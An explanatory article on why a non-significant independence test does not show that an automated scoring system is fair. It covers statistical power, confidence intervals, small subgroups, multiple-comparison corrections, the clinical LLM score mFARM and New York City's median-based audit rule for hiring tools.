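# Why a non-significant independence test does not establish fairness: what tests for equal group distributions can and cannot show

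## What an independence test asks about a scoring system

In audits of automated decision systems, an independence test is a statistical comparison of the scores given to people in different demographic groups. The score may be a job applicant's suitability rating, a credit rating, or a defendant's estimated risk of reoffending. If every group receives the same distribution of scores, the system satisfies a fairness criterion called independence. Auditors rarely see everyone the system will score, so they apply the test to a sample to judge whether the groups differ by more than chance would readily explain.

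Suppose an auditor has the suitability scores of 200 job applicants, 100 from each of two groups. The employer interviews everyone who reaches a fixed cut-off. In the sample, 50 applicants from group A and 44 from group B reach it. A standard test for comparing two shares gives a p-value of 0.40, well above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The employer asks whether the system is fair.

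Some published audit methods treat a non-significant result as showing that a system is fair. *Error Parity Fairness* (Gursoy and Kakadiaris, 2022) tests whether a system's prediction errors have the same distribution in every group, and concludes that the system is fair if the test finds no significant difference. *mFARM* (Adappanavar, Shailya and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar rule to language models that advise on clinical decisions. It presents each model with the same patients under twelve combinations of race and gender, and compares the outputs on five measures. A model with no significant difference on a measure counts as fair on that measure and gets the full score of 1.0. The size of a difference affects the score only if the test result is significant, so a large difference in a small sample can get the same score as no difference.

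### One equation, or one for every cut-off

For a yes-or-no decision and two groups, independence is a single equation: the system selects the same share of each group. A score is more demanding, because one employer may interview the top half of applicants and another only the top tenth. Agarwal, Dudík and Wu (2019), in *Fair Regression*, therefore state the criterion for all cut-offs at once. Writing $S$ for the score, they require for every value $z$ that

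$$P(S \ge z \mid \text{group A}) = P(S \ge z \mid \text{group B}).$$

Independence means that the same share of each group scores $z$ or more, for every $z$. Much of the literature calls this demographic parity or statistical parity and defines it the same way. For example, *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group.

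If two groups have equal shares above every cut-off, they also have equal shares within any range of scores. For example, the share scoring from 40 to 45 is the share at 40 or more minus the share above 45, and both of those are equal across the groups. Agarwal and colleagues rely on the more general fact that the cumulative distribution of a score determines its whole distribution.

The number of equations depends on the scale. A five-point rating has four, since everyone scores at least 1. A score that can take any value between 0 and 1 has uncountably many. Checking only some of the equations is not enough. For example, suppose a five-point system spreads group A evenly over the five marks and gives group B the marks 1 to 5 in the proportions 10%, 30%, 20%, 30% and 10%.

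| Cut-off | Share of group A selected | Share of group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 80% | 90% |
| 3 or more | 60% | 60% |
| 4 or more | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 20% | 10% |

An employer who interviews everyone scoring at least 3, or everyone scoring at least 4, selects both groups at the same rate, but one who interviews only people with the top mark selects group A at twice the rate of group B. Smola and Smola (2026) prove in *The Pokémon Theorem* that when a score can take infinitely many values, equal selection rates at any finite number of cut-offs, however large, do not certify independence. The auditor's p-value of 0.40 concerns only the employer's current cut-off, which is one of the many where independence requires equal rates.

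If a score satisfies independence, any decision rule that applies a single cut-off to it selects the same share of each group, so nobody has to repeat the analysis when the employer changes the cut-off. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, points out that this may no longer hold if different groups have different cut-offs.

### Errors, and other criteria

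Independence requires scores to have the same distribution in every group, regardless of people's actual outcomes. Separation requires this only among people with the same actual outcome. For a yes-or-no decision, separation means that false positive rates and false negative rates are each equal across groups.

Auditors can run the same tests on prediction errors, comparing each person's predicted value minus their actual value across groups. Gursoy and Kakadiaris test their own criterion, error parity, this way. *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* (2026) similarly examines software that estimates where a person is looking, using a t-test to compare the average angular error between each pair of groups.

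Error parity and separation are closely related, but a system can satisfy one without the other. Suppose a hiring system wrongly rejects 30% of qualified applicants and wrongly accepts 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, which satisfies separation. If half of group A and a fifth of group B are qualified, the system misjudges 20% of group A and 14% of group B.

A further criterion, sufficiency, requires people with the same score to have the same rate of actual outcomes in every group. The dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use for defendants, was a conflict between sufficiency and separation. As Smola and Smola recount, the news organisation ProPublica found in 2016 that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the system had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that defendants with the same score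 reoffended at the same rate whatever their race, which is compatible with ProPublica's finding.

Independence also conflicts with the other criteria whenever the groups differ in their base rates, the share of people in each group with the outcome in question. Suppose 50% of group A and 30% of group B would do the job well. Under sufficiency, people with the same score have the same success rate in both groups, and averaging those rates over everyone in a group gives the group's base rate. If the groups also had identical score distributions, the two averages would be equal. They are 50% and 30%, so no score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency. A score can satisfy both independence and separation here, but Smola and Smola show that it then carries no information about the outcome.

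Satisfying independence also does not make a system fair. *Classification* describes a company that chooses carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among applicants from another, while hiring the same share of each. Its acceptance rates satisfy independence exactly. But because of the company's carelessness, more of its hires from the second group will be unqualified, and that group will acquire a poor track record.

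### The system and the sample

All of these criteria describe how a system behaves in a population, here everyone who applies or will apply to the employer. *Classification* treats them as properties of a probability distribution. Anyone who knew that distribution could check directly whether a criterion holds, but the auditor has data on only 200 people drawn from it.

Samples from two groups can differ even when the system selects both groups at the same rate. Suppose it selects exactly 47% of each group in the population. Two samples of 100, one from each group, would then contain equal numbers of successful applicants only about 6 times in 100. The auditor's six-point gap might therefore be due to chance, but it might also match or understate the true gap between the groups.

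Significance testing handles this uncertainty by measuring how surprising the data would be if there were no difference. The assumption of no difference is the null hypothesis, which in the auditor's test is a population gap of 0 points in selection rates. The p-value is the probability, under that hypothesis, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one. Here it is about 0.40, because with no population gap, about 40 in every 100 pairs of samples this size would differ by six points or more in either direction.

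The p-value does not mean that the system has a 40% chance of being fair. *The ASA Statement on p values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, American Statistical Association, 2016) warns against reading a p-value as the probability that a hypothesis is true. It also warns that a fairly large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, since many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. In the auditor's sample, the observed gap is six points, so a population gap of six fits best. A gap of twelve fits about as well as a gap of zero, because both are six points from the observed gap.

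Auditors choose a significance level before seeing the data, usually 0.05, and reject the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. A false alarm is a rejection when the null hypothesis is true. At the 0.05 level, this happens in about 1 in 20 audits of systems that treat the groups alike. A missed difference is a failure to reject when the null hypothesis is false. If the system selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, an audit with 100 people from each group misses the difference about 70% of the time. Power is the probability of detecting a difference of a stated size and kind, which is about 30% in this example.

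Power grows with sample size, and Gursoy and Kakadiaris are too optimistic about small samples. They infer that their method works well with them because ten people, five from each group, can be enough for significance at the 0.01 level in a permutation test (a test that reshuffles the group labels to see how large a gap chance produces). A significant result is possible with ten people, but that doesn't mean the test has a good chance of producing one. The group labels can be assigned to ten people in 252 ways, and for a comparison of averages only the two most extreme assignments give a p-value below 0.01. To reach significance, every error in one group would have to exceed every error in the other. Gursoy and Kakadiaris also say that sample size will seldom be a worry because real systems make so many predictions, and their case study supports this, with at least 44,000 predictions for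 each forecasting model.

### A limit on only one kind of mistake

In computer science, an algorithm has one-sided error when only one of its two answers can be wrong. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (2024) defines this for property testers, algorithms that check whether a large object has some property by inspecting a few places in it. A tester with one-sided error always accepts an object that has the property but may also accept one that lacks it, so only its rejections are conclusive.

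The term also covers procedures, such as ordinary significance tests, that limit how often one answer is wrong but not how often the other is. When the groups do not differ, the auditor will wrongly report a difference at most 5% of the time, provided the test's assumptions hold. The test sets no such limit on how often the auditor misses a real difference.

This is because a real difference can be arbitrarily small. If the system selects 50% of group A and 49% of group B, an audit of 100 people from each group will miss the gap about 95% of the time. That is hardly better than ignoring the data and reporting a difference at random in one audit out of twenty. Some tests do worse. According to *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (2020), the permutation test in FairTest, a software tool for fairness audits, can reject less often than its nominal level when the groups differ. At a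 5% level, it would then miss more than 95% of such cases.

If a group is small enough, the test can miss even an enormous difference every time. Suppose a system turns down half of all applicants and the sample contains four people from a minority group. The strongest possible evidence of a higher rejection rate for that group is that all four were turned down. But a system that turned down half of the group would also produce this result by chance one time in sixteen, a probability of 0.0625, so no sample of four can give a p-value below 0.05. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) calculates, for each group size and overall rejection rate, how high the group's own rejection rate must be for the result to be significant.

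Property testers with two-sided error limit both mistakes, but they are designed to detect only objects that are at least a stated distance from having the property. An auditor can do the same by setting a margin, the largest group difference they would accept, and collecting enough data to detect anything larger.

One-sided error is easy to confuse with a one-tailed test, which many statisticians call a one-sided test. A one-tailed test looks for a difference in only one direction, such as a lower selection rate in group B. On the auditor's data, it would halve the p-value from 0.40 to 0.20. The asymmetry between the two mistakes would remain, because both kinds of test limit the false alarm rate to 5% but set no limit on the rate of missed differences.

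### From "not significant" to "fair"

The auditor's result does not establish that the scoring system is fair, for three reasons. First, there may be too little data for even a large difference to reach significance. Second, the test may be unable to detect the difference however many people the auditor adds. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* gives an example in which a model's errors depend heavily on group membership but have zero correlation with it, so a test of correlation would miss the dependence. Third, independence is only one meaning of fairness, and a careless employer can satisfy it by hiring the same share of each group.

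## What a non-significant result allows an auditor to say

A non-significant result may come from a system that treats two groups alike, or from an audit too small to detect a difference in treatment. The p-value alone cannot distinguish these cases, because a significance test is designed only to support the conclusion that the groups differ.

A small p-value means that a gap as large as the one in the sample would be rare if the system selected both groups at the same rate. The auditor can therefore argue that either something rare has happened or the system selects the groups at different rates. This argument can lead to a false conclusion, but only at the false alarm rate the auditor has chosen.

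An auditor can't conclude from a large p-value that a system selects both groups at the same rate. A small sample gap is common when the rates are equal, but it may be nearly as common when they are unequal. With 100 applicants from each group, about 95% of audits find no significant difference when the selection rates are equal, and about 71% find none when the system selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B.

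Wasserstein and Lazar describe a p-value as an indication of how incompatible the data are with a stated hypothesis. A large p-value means that the data are compatible with equality, but they may also be compatible with unequal selection rates. An auditor can check by testing other population gaps in the same way. In the running example, the system selected 50 of 100 applicants from group A and 44 of 100 from group B. A test at the 0.05 level would not reject any population gap between about 8 percentage points in favour of group B and about 20 in favour of group A. This range, the 95% confidence interval, contains zero, so the result is non-significant, but it also contains gaps that most employers would want to know about.

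Medical statisticians have long complained about people treating a non-significant result as evidence of no difference. Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, describe a trial that compared a drug with an injection procedure for bleeding from enlarged veins. The trialists had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. With so few patients, the trial had a 5% chance of a significant result even if the treatments differed by as much as the trialists thought worthwhile. The trialists concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

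Even several non-significant results are not necessarily evidence of no difference. Altman and Bland recount that only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack found a significant effect. When researchers combined all 24, they found a highly significant 22% reduction in mortality. Most of the individual trials had been too small to detect it.

Reading a non-significant result as "no effect" remains a common mistake. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* (2025) examined articles from ten journals and estimated that about 81% of those discussing a non-significant effect may have made it. The estimates for 2009, 2015 and 2021 were all between 78% and 85%. How researchers present a result makes some difference. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026), a review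 of 55 studies, describes surveys of Australian university students. When the students saw non-significant results as test results, 39% took them to mean "no effect", compared with 13% when they saw confidence intervals.

Fairness researchers differ in how they treat non-significant results. *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) states that failing to reject equality does not show that groups are similar, and uses significance tests only for preliminary screening. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) certifies fairness whenever its test does not reject equality. In *KAISEN*, a study of audit methods for clinical risk models, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) note that an audit can come back clean because there is no disparity, because it examined the wrong features, or because the subgroup was too small, and that the printed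 output looks the same in each case.

### Why a p-value of 0.80 does not measure fairness

The p-value depends on the number of people in the audit as well as on the gap between the groups, so a system with a p-value of 0.80 is not necessarily fairer than one with 0.10.

Suppose two vendors submit audits of their hiring systems. The first audits 30 applicants from each group, and its system selects 15 from group A and 14 from group B, which gives a p-value of 0.80. The second audits 10,000 applicants from each group, and its system selects 5,000 and 4,850, which gives a p-value of 0.03. A buyer who ranked the systems by p-value would choose the first, even though the gap between its observed selection rates is 3.3 percentage points and the gap for the second is 1.5.

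The confidence intervals suggest choosing the second system instead. For the first system, the interval runs from 22 points in favour of group B to 29 points in favour of group A. For the second, it runs from 0.1 to 2.9 points in favour of group A. The second vendor has good evidence that its system's gap is at most about three points, while the first vendor's system could have a gap ten times as large. If the first vendor had found the same percentages among 3,000 applicants from each group, its p-value would have been 0.01.

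The p-value would be a poor score even if every audit had the same size. When a system has no gap and the sample is reasonably large, the p-value is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. It exceeds 0.80 in about one audit in five and falls between 0.10 and 0.30 about as often. A vendor who repeated the audit with new applicants could easily get 0.25 instead of 0.80 without any change to the system.

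### How much a non-significant result counts against a gap

A non-significant result can still be evidence against a gap between groups. The strength of that evidence depends on the test's power, which the auditor can calculate only after specifying the size of the gap to detect.

Take a system that selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B, and an audit of 50 people from each group. For a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, the sample gap has to reach about

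$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n}},$$

where $\bar p$ is the average selection rate, here 0.45, and $n$ is the number of people per group. With $n = 50$ this comes to 19.5 points, almost twice the true gap. Sample gaps vary around the true gap of 10 points with a standard deviation of about 9.9 points, so reaching 19.5 takes a sample almost one standard deviation above average. That happens in about 17% of audits. The other 83% find nothing.

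With more people, a smaller gap in the sample is enough for a significant result, while the true gap stays at 10 points. A test with about 385 people per group has 80% power, a common target in study design, and a test with 1,000 per group has over 99%.

With Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, an auditor can use these figures to calculate how likely it is that a system with a non-significant result has no gap. Suppose that half of all audited systems have this ten-point gap and half have none. In 200 audits with 50 people per group, about 95 of the 100 systems without a gap would give a non-significant result, and so would about 83 of the 100 systems with the gap. Of these 178 systems, 95 have no gap, so a non-significant result raises the probability of no gap from 50% to about 53%.

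With 1,000 people per group, the 100 audits of systems without a gap again produce about 95 non-significant results, while the 100 audits of systems with the gap produce fewer than one on average. A non-significant result now raises the chance that the system has no gap from 50% to over 99%.

| People per group | Sample gap needed for significance | Power against the ten-point gap | Chance of no gap after a non-significant result |
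|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19.5 points | 17% | 53% |
| 100 | 13.8 points | 29% | 57% |
| 385 | 7.0 points | 80% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 4.4 points | over 99% | over 99% |

In general, a non-significant result at the 0.05 level multiplies the odds of "no gap" against the stated gap by

$$\frac{0.95}{1-\text{power}}.$$

This factor is about 1.1 with 50 people per group, nearly 5 with 385, and about 175 with 1,000. The starting odds matter as well. If 80% of audited systems had the ten-point gap, a non-significant result would raise the chance of no gap from 20% to only 22% with 50 people per group, to about 54% with 385, and to about 98% with 1,000.

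This calculation is consistent with the American Statistical Association's warning that a large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because the warning concerns a p-value taken by itself. Wasserstein and Lazar explain that the ASA statement is kept reasonably simple by leaving out alternative hypotheses and power. An auditor can't tell from a p-value of 0.40 alone whether the audit had a 17% or a 99% chance of detecting a ten-point gap, but can work it out if they also know the sample size and the approximate selection rates.

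A non-significant result is evidence only against the stated gap and larger ones. An audit with 1,000 people per group has only about 27% power to detect a three-point gap, such as 50% against 47%. If half of all systems had that gap and half had none, a non-significant result would raise the chance of no gap from 50% to about 57%. The same audit therefore nearly rules out a ten-point gap but leaves a three-point gap quite plausible. Real systems have gaps of every size, so a non-significant result from a large audit is better evidence that the gap is small than that it is zero. Equivalence tests check directly whether the gap is small, by taking a gap of at least a chosen size as the null hypothesis.

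Reporting only that a result is non-significant also leaves out information. In the running example, with 100 people per group, the chance of no gap in the table is 57%, based only on the p-value being above 0.05. But the auditor also knows that the sample gap was six points in favour of group A, and six is closer to ten than to zero. A six-point sample gap is about 1.2 times as likely under the ten-point gap as under no gap, so the chance of no gap falls from 50% to about 45%. A non-significant result can therefore come with data that slightly favour the gap the auditor was worried about, so the auditor should also report the sample gap and its confidence interval.

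### Which gap to use when calculating power

Some analysts calculate power after the audit, treating the observed gap as the true one. In the running example, they would find that an audit with 100 people per group detects a six-point gap about 14% of the time.

Power calculated from the observed gap adds almost nothing to the p-value, because for a test like this one it depends almost entirely on the p-value. A p-value of exactly 0.05 gives power of about 50%, 0.40 gives about 14%, and 0.80 gives about 6%. Every non-significant result would therefore seem to come from an audit with less than about 50% power, even if the audit covered a million people. The calculation also ranks audits backwards. Among audits of the same size, those with sample gaps closest to zero have the lowest calculated power, so the audits whose data fit equality best would appear least informative.

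The relevant gap is one that would matter to the people affected by the system or responsible for it. For a hiring system, the employer and the auditor might agree before seeing any data that a ten-percentage-point difference in selection rates would be unacceptable, then use the power calculation to decide how many applicants to include. If the data already exist, they can still calculate power for that gap, because the calculation needs the sample size and rough selection rates but not the observed difference.

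With 100 people per group, the auditor could report a sample gap of six points in favour of group A, with a 95% confidence interval from 8 points in favour of group B to 20 points in favour of group A. They could add that the audit had about a 29% chance of detecting a ten-point gap and about an 83% chance of detecting a 20-point gap, such as 50% against 30%. This gives an employer some reassurance about very large gaps but little about a ten-point one.

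A power calculation for selection rates at one cut-off does not carry over to other cut-offs or to the shape of the score distributions.

### Small groups

Audits usually have far more data on some groups than on others, and the smaller group limits the power. Suppose an auditor has 2,000 applicants, 1,800 from group A and 200 from group B, and the system again selects 50% and 40%. The audit has about 77% power, the same as with 720 applicants split equally between the groups. Adding any number of applicants from group A would raise the power to at most about 81%, because the rate for group B would still be estimated from 200 people.

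The problem is worse for groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as Black women over 45. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* proposes a procedure that compares such a group's selection rate with everyone else's and chooses a method based on how much data there is. If there are at least 30 selected and 30 rejected people both inside and outside the group, it uses a Wald test, which divides the gap between the two rates in the sample by its estimated standard error and relies on a normal approximation. Otherwise it uses a Bayesian method, which starts from a prior distribution that favours no particular pattern of results, updates it with the observed counts, and draws many values of the gap from the updated distribution. If the middle 95% of these values excludes zero, the procedure reports a violation.

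Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, calls the group sizes at which no result could be significant the "no-power zone". If the system rejects half of everyone, a group of ten needs at least nine rejections before the procedure reports that the group is disadvantaged. If the system rejects 90% of everyone, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members before the procedure reports a disadvantage.

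A sample large enough to leave the no-power zone can produce a significant result, but that result may still be unlikely. Suppose a system rejects 50% of people overall and 70% of people in one group. In a sample of ten from that group, nine or more rejections would occur only about 15% of the time. An auditor who uses the edge of the zone as the minimum sample size will still miss most real differences.

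*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* compares its procedure with a common rule that flags any gap above ten points. It uses two standard datasets, the COMPAS data on criminal defendants and the Adult data on income, and repeats each audit on 20 random splits. For one small group in the COMPAS data, the ten-point rule found a violation in about half the splits, while the size-adaptive procedure gave the same answer in every split. For a large group in the Adult data, the procedure detected a gap too small for the ten-point rule to flag.

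This is a better way to decide when to flag a group. But consistency is weak evidence that a test is right about small groups, because a test with little power produces a non-significant result almost every time, whether or not there is a gap. The procedure also defines a violation of statistical parity as a rejection of the null hypothesis, so the same system can violate parity in an audit of 10,000 people and not in an audit of 50. It would be clearer to treat the violation as a fact about the system and the rejection as evidence of it.

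*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on the size-adaptive procedure and replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number, the significant excess. This is the distance from zero to the nearer end of the confidence interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. A gap of 15 points with an interval from 4 to 26 scores 4 points, and the same gap with an interval from −2 to 32 scores zero. A score of zero means only that the audit has not certified a gap. A system with no gap can score zero, and so can a system with a large gap if the group is small enough.

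Comparing error rates leaves even fewer people in each group. To compare how often a clinical model misses a disease, an auditor can use only the patients who have it. If 10% of a subgroup of 300 patients have the disease, the comparison includes only 30 people from that subgroup. Roy and colleagues found signs that the disparities an audit flags depend partly on where it has enough data. Using synthetic data covering 16 diseases and 15 patient characteristics, such as income and insurance status, they counted how often each characteristic showed a significant difference in error rates. This count correlated only moderately with the size of the difference (rank correlation 0.56), but the correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each difference by the smallest one the audit could reliably detect.

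### Many comparisons

An auditor who tests many subgroups is likely to find at least one significant difference by chance. In 20 independent tests of a system with no gaps, the probability of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level is about 64%. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a difference counts as significant only if its p-value is below 0.0025. The correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, but it makes real differences harder to detect.

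Suppose an auditor has 1,000 applicants from each of two groups and compares the groups within age bands of equal size. The system selects 50% of group A and 40% of group B in every band.

| Age bands | People per group in each band | Power in each band, uncorrected | Power in each band, with Bonferroni correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 5 | 200 | 52% | 28% |
| 10 | 100 | 29% | 8% |
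| 20 | 50 | 17% | 2% |

With 20 bands and a correction for multiple testing, about 65% of audits find no significant difference in any band, even though each has a ten-point gap. A single test on the undivided data would almost always detect the gap. To restore 80% power in every band, the auditor would need about 740 people per group in each, or roughly 29,500 in total, compared with about 770 in total for a single test.

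A gap may exist in only one subgroup, so an auditor who never splits the data can also miss it. If the system treats the groups alike in nine of ten age bands and has a ten-point gap in the other, the overall gap is one point. A test of all 2,000 applicants has about a 7% chance of detecting that gap, and a test within the affected band, corrected for multiple testing, has about an 8% chance of detecting the ten-point gap. To improve those chances, the auditor needs more data or a prior reason to concentrate on that band.

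Some corrections reduce power less than Bonferroni does. Roy and colleagues use the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of flagged differences that are false alarms but allows a higher chance of at least one false alarm. All such corrections limit false alarms but not missed differences. A company could therefore get a clean audit more easily by testing more subgroups, since each additional test makes the threshold stricter for all the others. Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose how many hypotheses they explored, mainly to expose people who search for significant results. In a fairness audit, the same disclosure would expose a company that had added subgroups to make significant results less likely.

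### Power in educational data

Education researchers often check whether a model that predicts grades or dropout works equally well for different groups of students. One popular measure is ABROCA, the area between two groups' ROC curves. An ROC curve shows the share of students with the outcome whom the model flags at each cut-off, plotted against the share flagged among students without the outcome. The area under one group's curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random student in that group with the outcome scores higher than a random one without it. If two groups have the same curve, ABROCA is zero. ABROCA therefore compares how well the model separates students with and without the outcome within each group, not whether the groups receive the same scores.

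In *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment*, Borchers (2025) measured how often a test based on ABROCA detected known differences. Random variation alone makes ABROCA positive in a sample, and Borchers found that its values fit none of the standard distributions he tried. He therefore used a permutation test with ABROCA as the measure of the gap. He ran this test repeatedly on simulated data in which the two groups' AUCs differed by 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20. The test sets had 100 to 2,000 students, a typical range for the field.

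With 1,000 students, 500 in each group, the test reached 80% power only for AUC differences of 0.10 or more. For a difference of 0.05, power stayed below 80% even with 2,000 students. Borchers then fixed the AUCs at 0.8 and 0.7 and made the data unbalanced, so that 90% of students belonged to one group, 90% had the same outcome, or both. In each case, power remained low even with 2,000 students.

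Real studies are often unbalanced in both ways, since minority groups are small and few students drop out. Researchers also usually keep only about 20% of their data for testing, so a dataset of 5,000 students leaves 1,000 for the fairness test. According to Borchers, earlier studies that reported fair models typically did not consider power. His results mean that a non-significant ABROCA test in a typical study gives little reason to rule out an AUC difference of 0.05. He leaves it to practitioners and policymakers to decide whether such a difference matters. His results do not show that the earlier models were unfair, and simulated data may differ from real student records. He suggests pooling data from several institutions to get larger test sets.

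### A clinical score that counts non-significant gaps as zero

The clinical fairness score mFARM treats "not significant" as "fair", giving a model a perfect 1.0 on any measure without a significant difference. On three of its five measures, Adappanavar and colleagues first test across all groups, and compare the groups individually only if that test is significant. On the other two, they compare the groups individually from the start. The score on every measure is one minus the average size of the differences, with non-significant differences counted as zero.

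The size of the difference that a non-significant test can miss depends on the number of patients. Adappanavar and colleagues test a model on 1,020 emergency cases, where it decides whether a patient needs immediate intervention, and on 273 hospital cases, where it decides whether to offer opioid painkillers. For each case, they record the probability the model gives to "yes", once with no mention of race or gender and once for each of twelve combinations of the two.

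One of the measures compares the distribution of these probabilities for each combination with the distribution for the neutral prompt. It uses the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. At whichever cut-off the two versions differ most, this distance equals the difference in the share of patients above it. With twelve comparisons, the Bonferroni correction lowers the significance level to 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. For two samples of $n$ cases each, the standard large-sample approximation then puts the smallest significant distance at

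$$\sqrt{-\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\left(\frac{0.05/12}{2}\right)}\;\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

This is about 0.150 for 273 cases and 0.078 for 1,020. Without the correction, the figures would be about 0.116 and 0.060.

In the opioid test set, a distance of 0.14 would therefore count as zero. At some cut-off, the model could recommend opioids to 14 percentage points fewer patients when the prompt describes them as Black women than when it mentions no race or gender, and still score 1.0 on this measure. Two demographic groups could differ by even more, because the measure compares each group only with the neutral prompt. If one group were 14 points above the neutral prompt and another 14 points below it at the same cut-off, they would be 28 points apart and the score would still be 1.0.

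These thresholds come from a formula that, like the ordinary Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, treats the two samples as independent. But the thirteen prompts for each case describe the same patient, so the model's answers to them are likely to be similar. Chance then produces smaller gaps than it would between unrelated patients, which makes the test's threshold larger than necessary. A paired test could detect smaller differences in the same 273 cases. mFARM already uses paired tests to look for shifts in the average.

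With full clinical information in the prompt, the four original models scored 1.00 for equal variance on both tasks, and 1.00 on the Kolmogorov-Smirnov measure in seven of eight cases. Adappanavar and colleagues take the variance scores to suggest the models are highly stable across groups. They may be right, since detailed medical facts could easily outweigh a mention of race or gender. The tests can also detect large differences. When the prompt contains only the patient's age and main complaint, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov score of one model, Qwen, falls from 1.00 to 0.28. But a score of 1.00 does not show whether the largest distance was 0.01 or 0.14. Reporting the distances and the smallest distance the test could detect would settle this.

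mFARM does look for more kinds of difference than many audits. Adappanavar and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a hypothetical model that gives four patients in one group probabilities of 0.72, 0.68, 0.71 and 0.69, and four clinically identical patients in another group 0.95, 0.45, 0.90 and 0.50. Both groups average 0.70, so a comparison of averages would find no difference with any number of patients. mFARM's variance test is designed to catch this pattern, and its Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can also detect it given enough cases.

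## Why equal medians do not guarantee equal score distributions

Comparing medians has the same weakness as comparing averages. The median is the middle score in a group, with half of the group on either side. Two groups with the same score distribution must have the same median, so different medians prove that the distributions differ, but the distributions can also differ when the medians are equal. An auditor who finds equal medians knows only that a cut-off at the shared median selects half of each group, and any other cut-off may still select the groups at different rates.

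Equal medians do not guarantee equal score distributions, even when the medians are exact population values rather than sample estimates. If an auditor calculated each group's median from every score a system would ever give and found the two equal, that match alone would not show that the system satisfied independence.

### Equal medians with unequal selection rates

In this example, a system's scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, in each group. Both groups have a mean and median of 50, but the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 10 in group A and 20 in group B. The table gives each group's selection rate at five cut-offs and the impact ratio, which is the lower rate divided by the higher one.

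| Cut-off | Share of group A selected | Share of group B selected | Impact ratio | Group selected less often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 97.7% | 84.1% | 0.86 | B |
| 40 | 84.1% | 69.1% | 0.82 | B |
| 50 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 | neither |
| 60 | 15.9% | 30.9% | 0.51 | A |
| 70 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.14 | A |

An employer who interviews everyone scoring at least 70 selects group A at about one-seventh of the rate for group B, but lowering the cut-off to 40 would select group A more often than group B. Which group the system disadvantages therefore depends on the cut-off.

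The impact ratio makes group B's disadvantage look mild. US employers often judge impact ratios by the four-fifths rule, a guideline under which a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign. In this example, group B's ratio is at least 0.82 at every cut-off, so the system would never be flagged for disadvantaging group B. But a cut-off of 30 rejects 15.9% of group B and only 2.3% of group A, the same percentages that a cut-off of 70 selects. When an employer selects most of both groups, the ratio of selection rates stays close to 1 even if one group is rejected much more often.

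Because the groups' true medians are equal, a valid test of medians will give a significant result no more often than its false alarm rate. A test's blind spot is the set of real differences it can't reliably detect, however large the sample. Rank tests, which compare the order of people's scores, also have a blind spot.

Equal medians are even less informative when many people share the same score. Suppose a tool grades applicants low, medium or high. In group A, 10% are low, 45% medium and 45% high. In group B, 45% are low, 45% medium and 10% high. The median grade is medium in both groups, but group A does better at both possible cut-offs. 90% of group A score medium or above, compared with 55% of group B, and 45% of group A score high, compared with 10% of group B.

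### New York City's rule for hiring tools that give scores

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 makes the median the basis of a required bias measure. The law covers automated tools that employers use to assess job applicants or candidates for promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and wrote the rules on what auditors must calculate.

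The first draft of those rules, in DCWP's *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules* (2022), compared means. Auditors would have divided each group's average score by the highest-scoring group's average. In the draft's example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit", and Hispanic women average 47 while white men average 86, which gives Hispanic women an impact ratio of 0.547.

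A ratio of averages depends on where the scale starts. If the vendor added 100 points to every score and employers raised their cut-offs by the same amount, they would select the same people, but the ratio for Hispanic women would rise to 147/186, or 0.79. A vendor could improve its audit results this way without changing how the tool ranks anyone.

DCWP replaced this measure. It proposed a second version of the rules in December 2022 (DCWP, 2023), and the final text, section 5-301 of *The Rules of the City of New York*, took effect in May 2023. For a tool that scores people, the auditor finds the median score of the full sample, then calculates each group's "scoring rate", which is the share of the group that scores above that median (AGORA, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*). The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate.

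Adding 100 points to every score doesn't affect this measure, because the same people remain above the median. The measure can also detect some differences that comparing the groups' own medians would miss. In the example with the low, medium and high grades, if the groups are the same size, the median of the full sample is medium. The auditor would find 45% of group A and 10% of group B above it, and report a ratio of 0.22.

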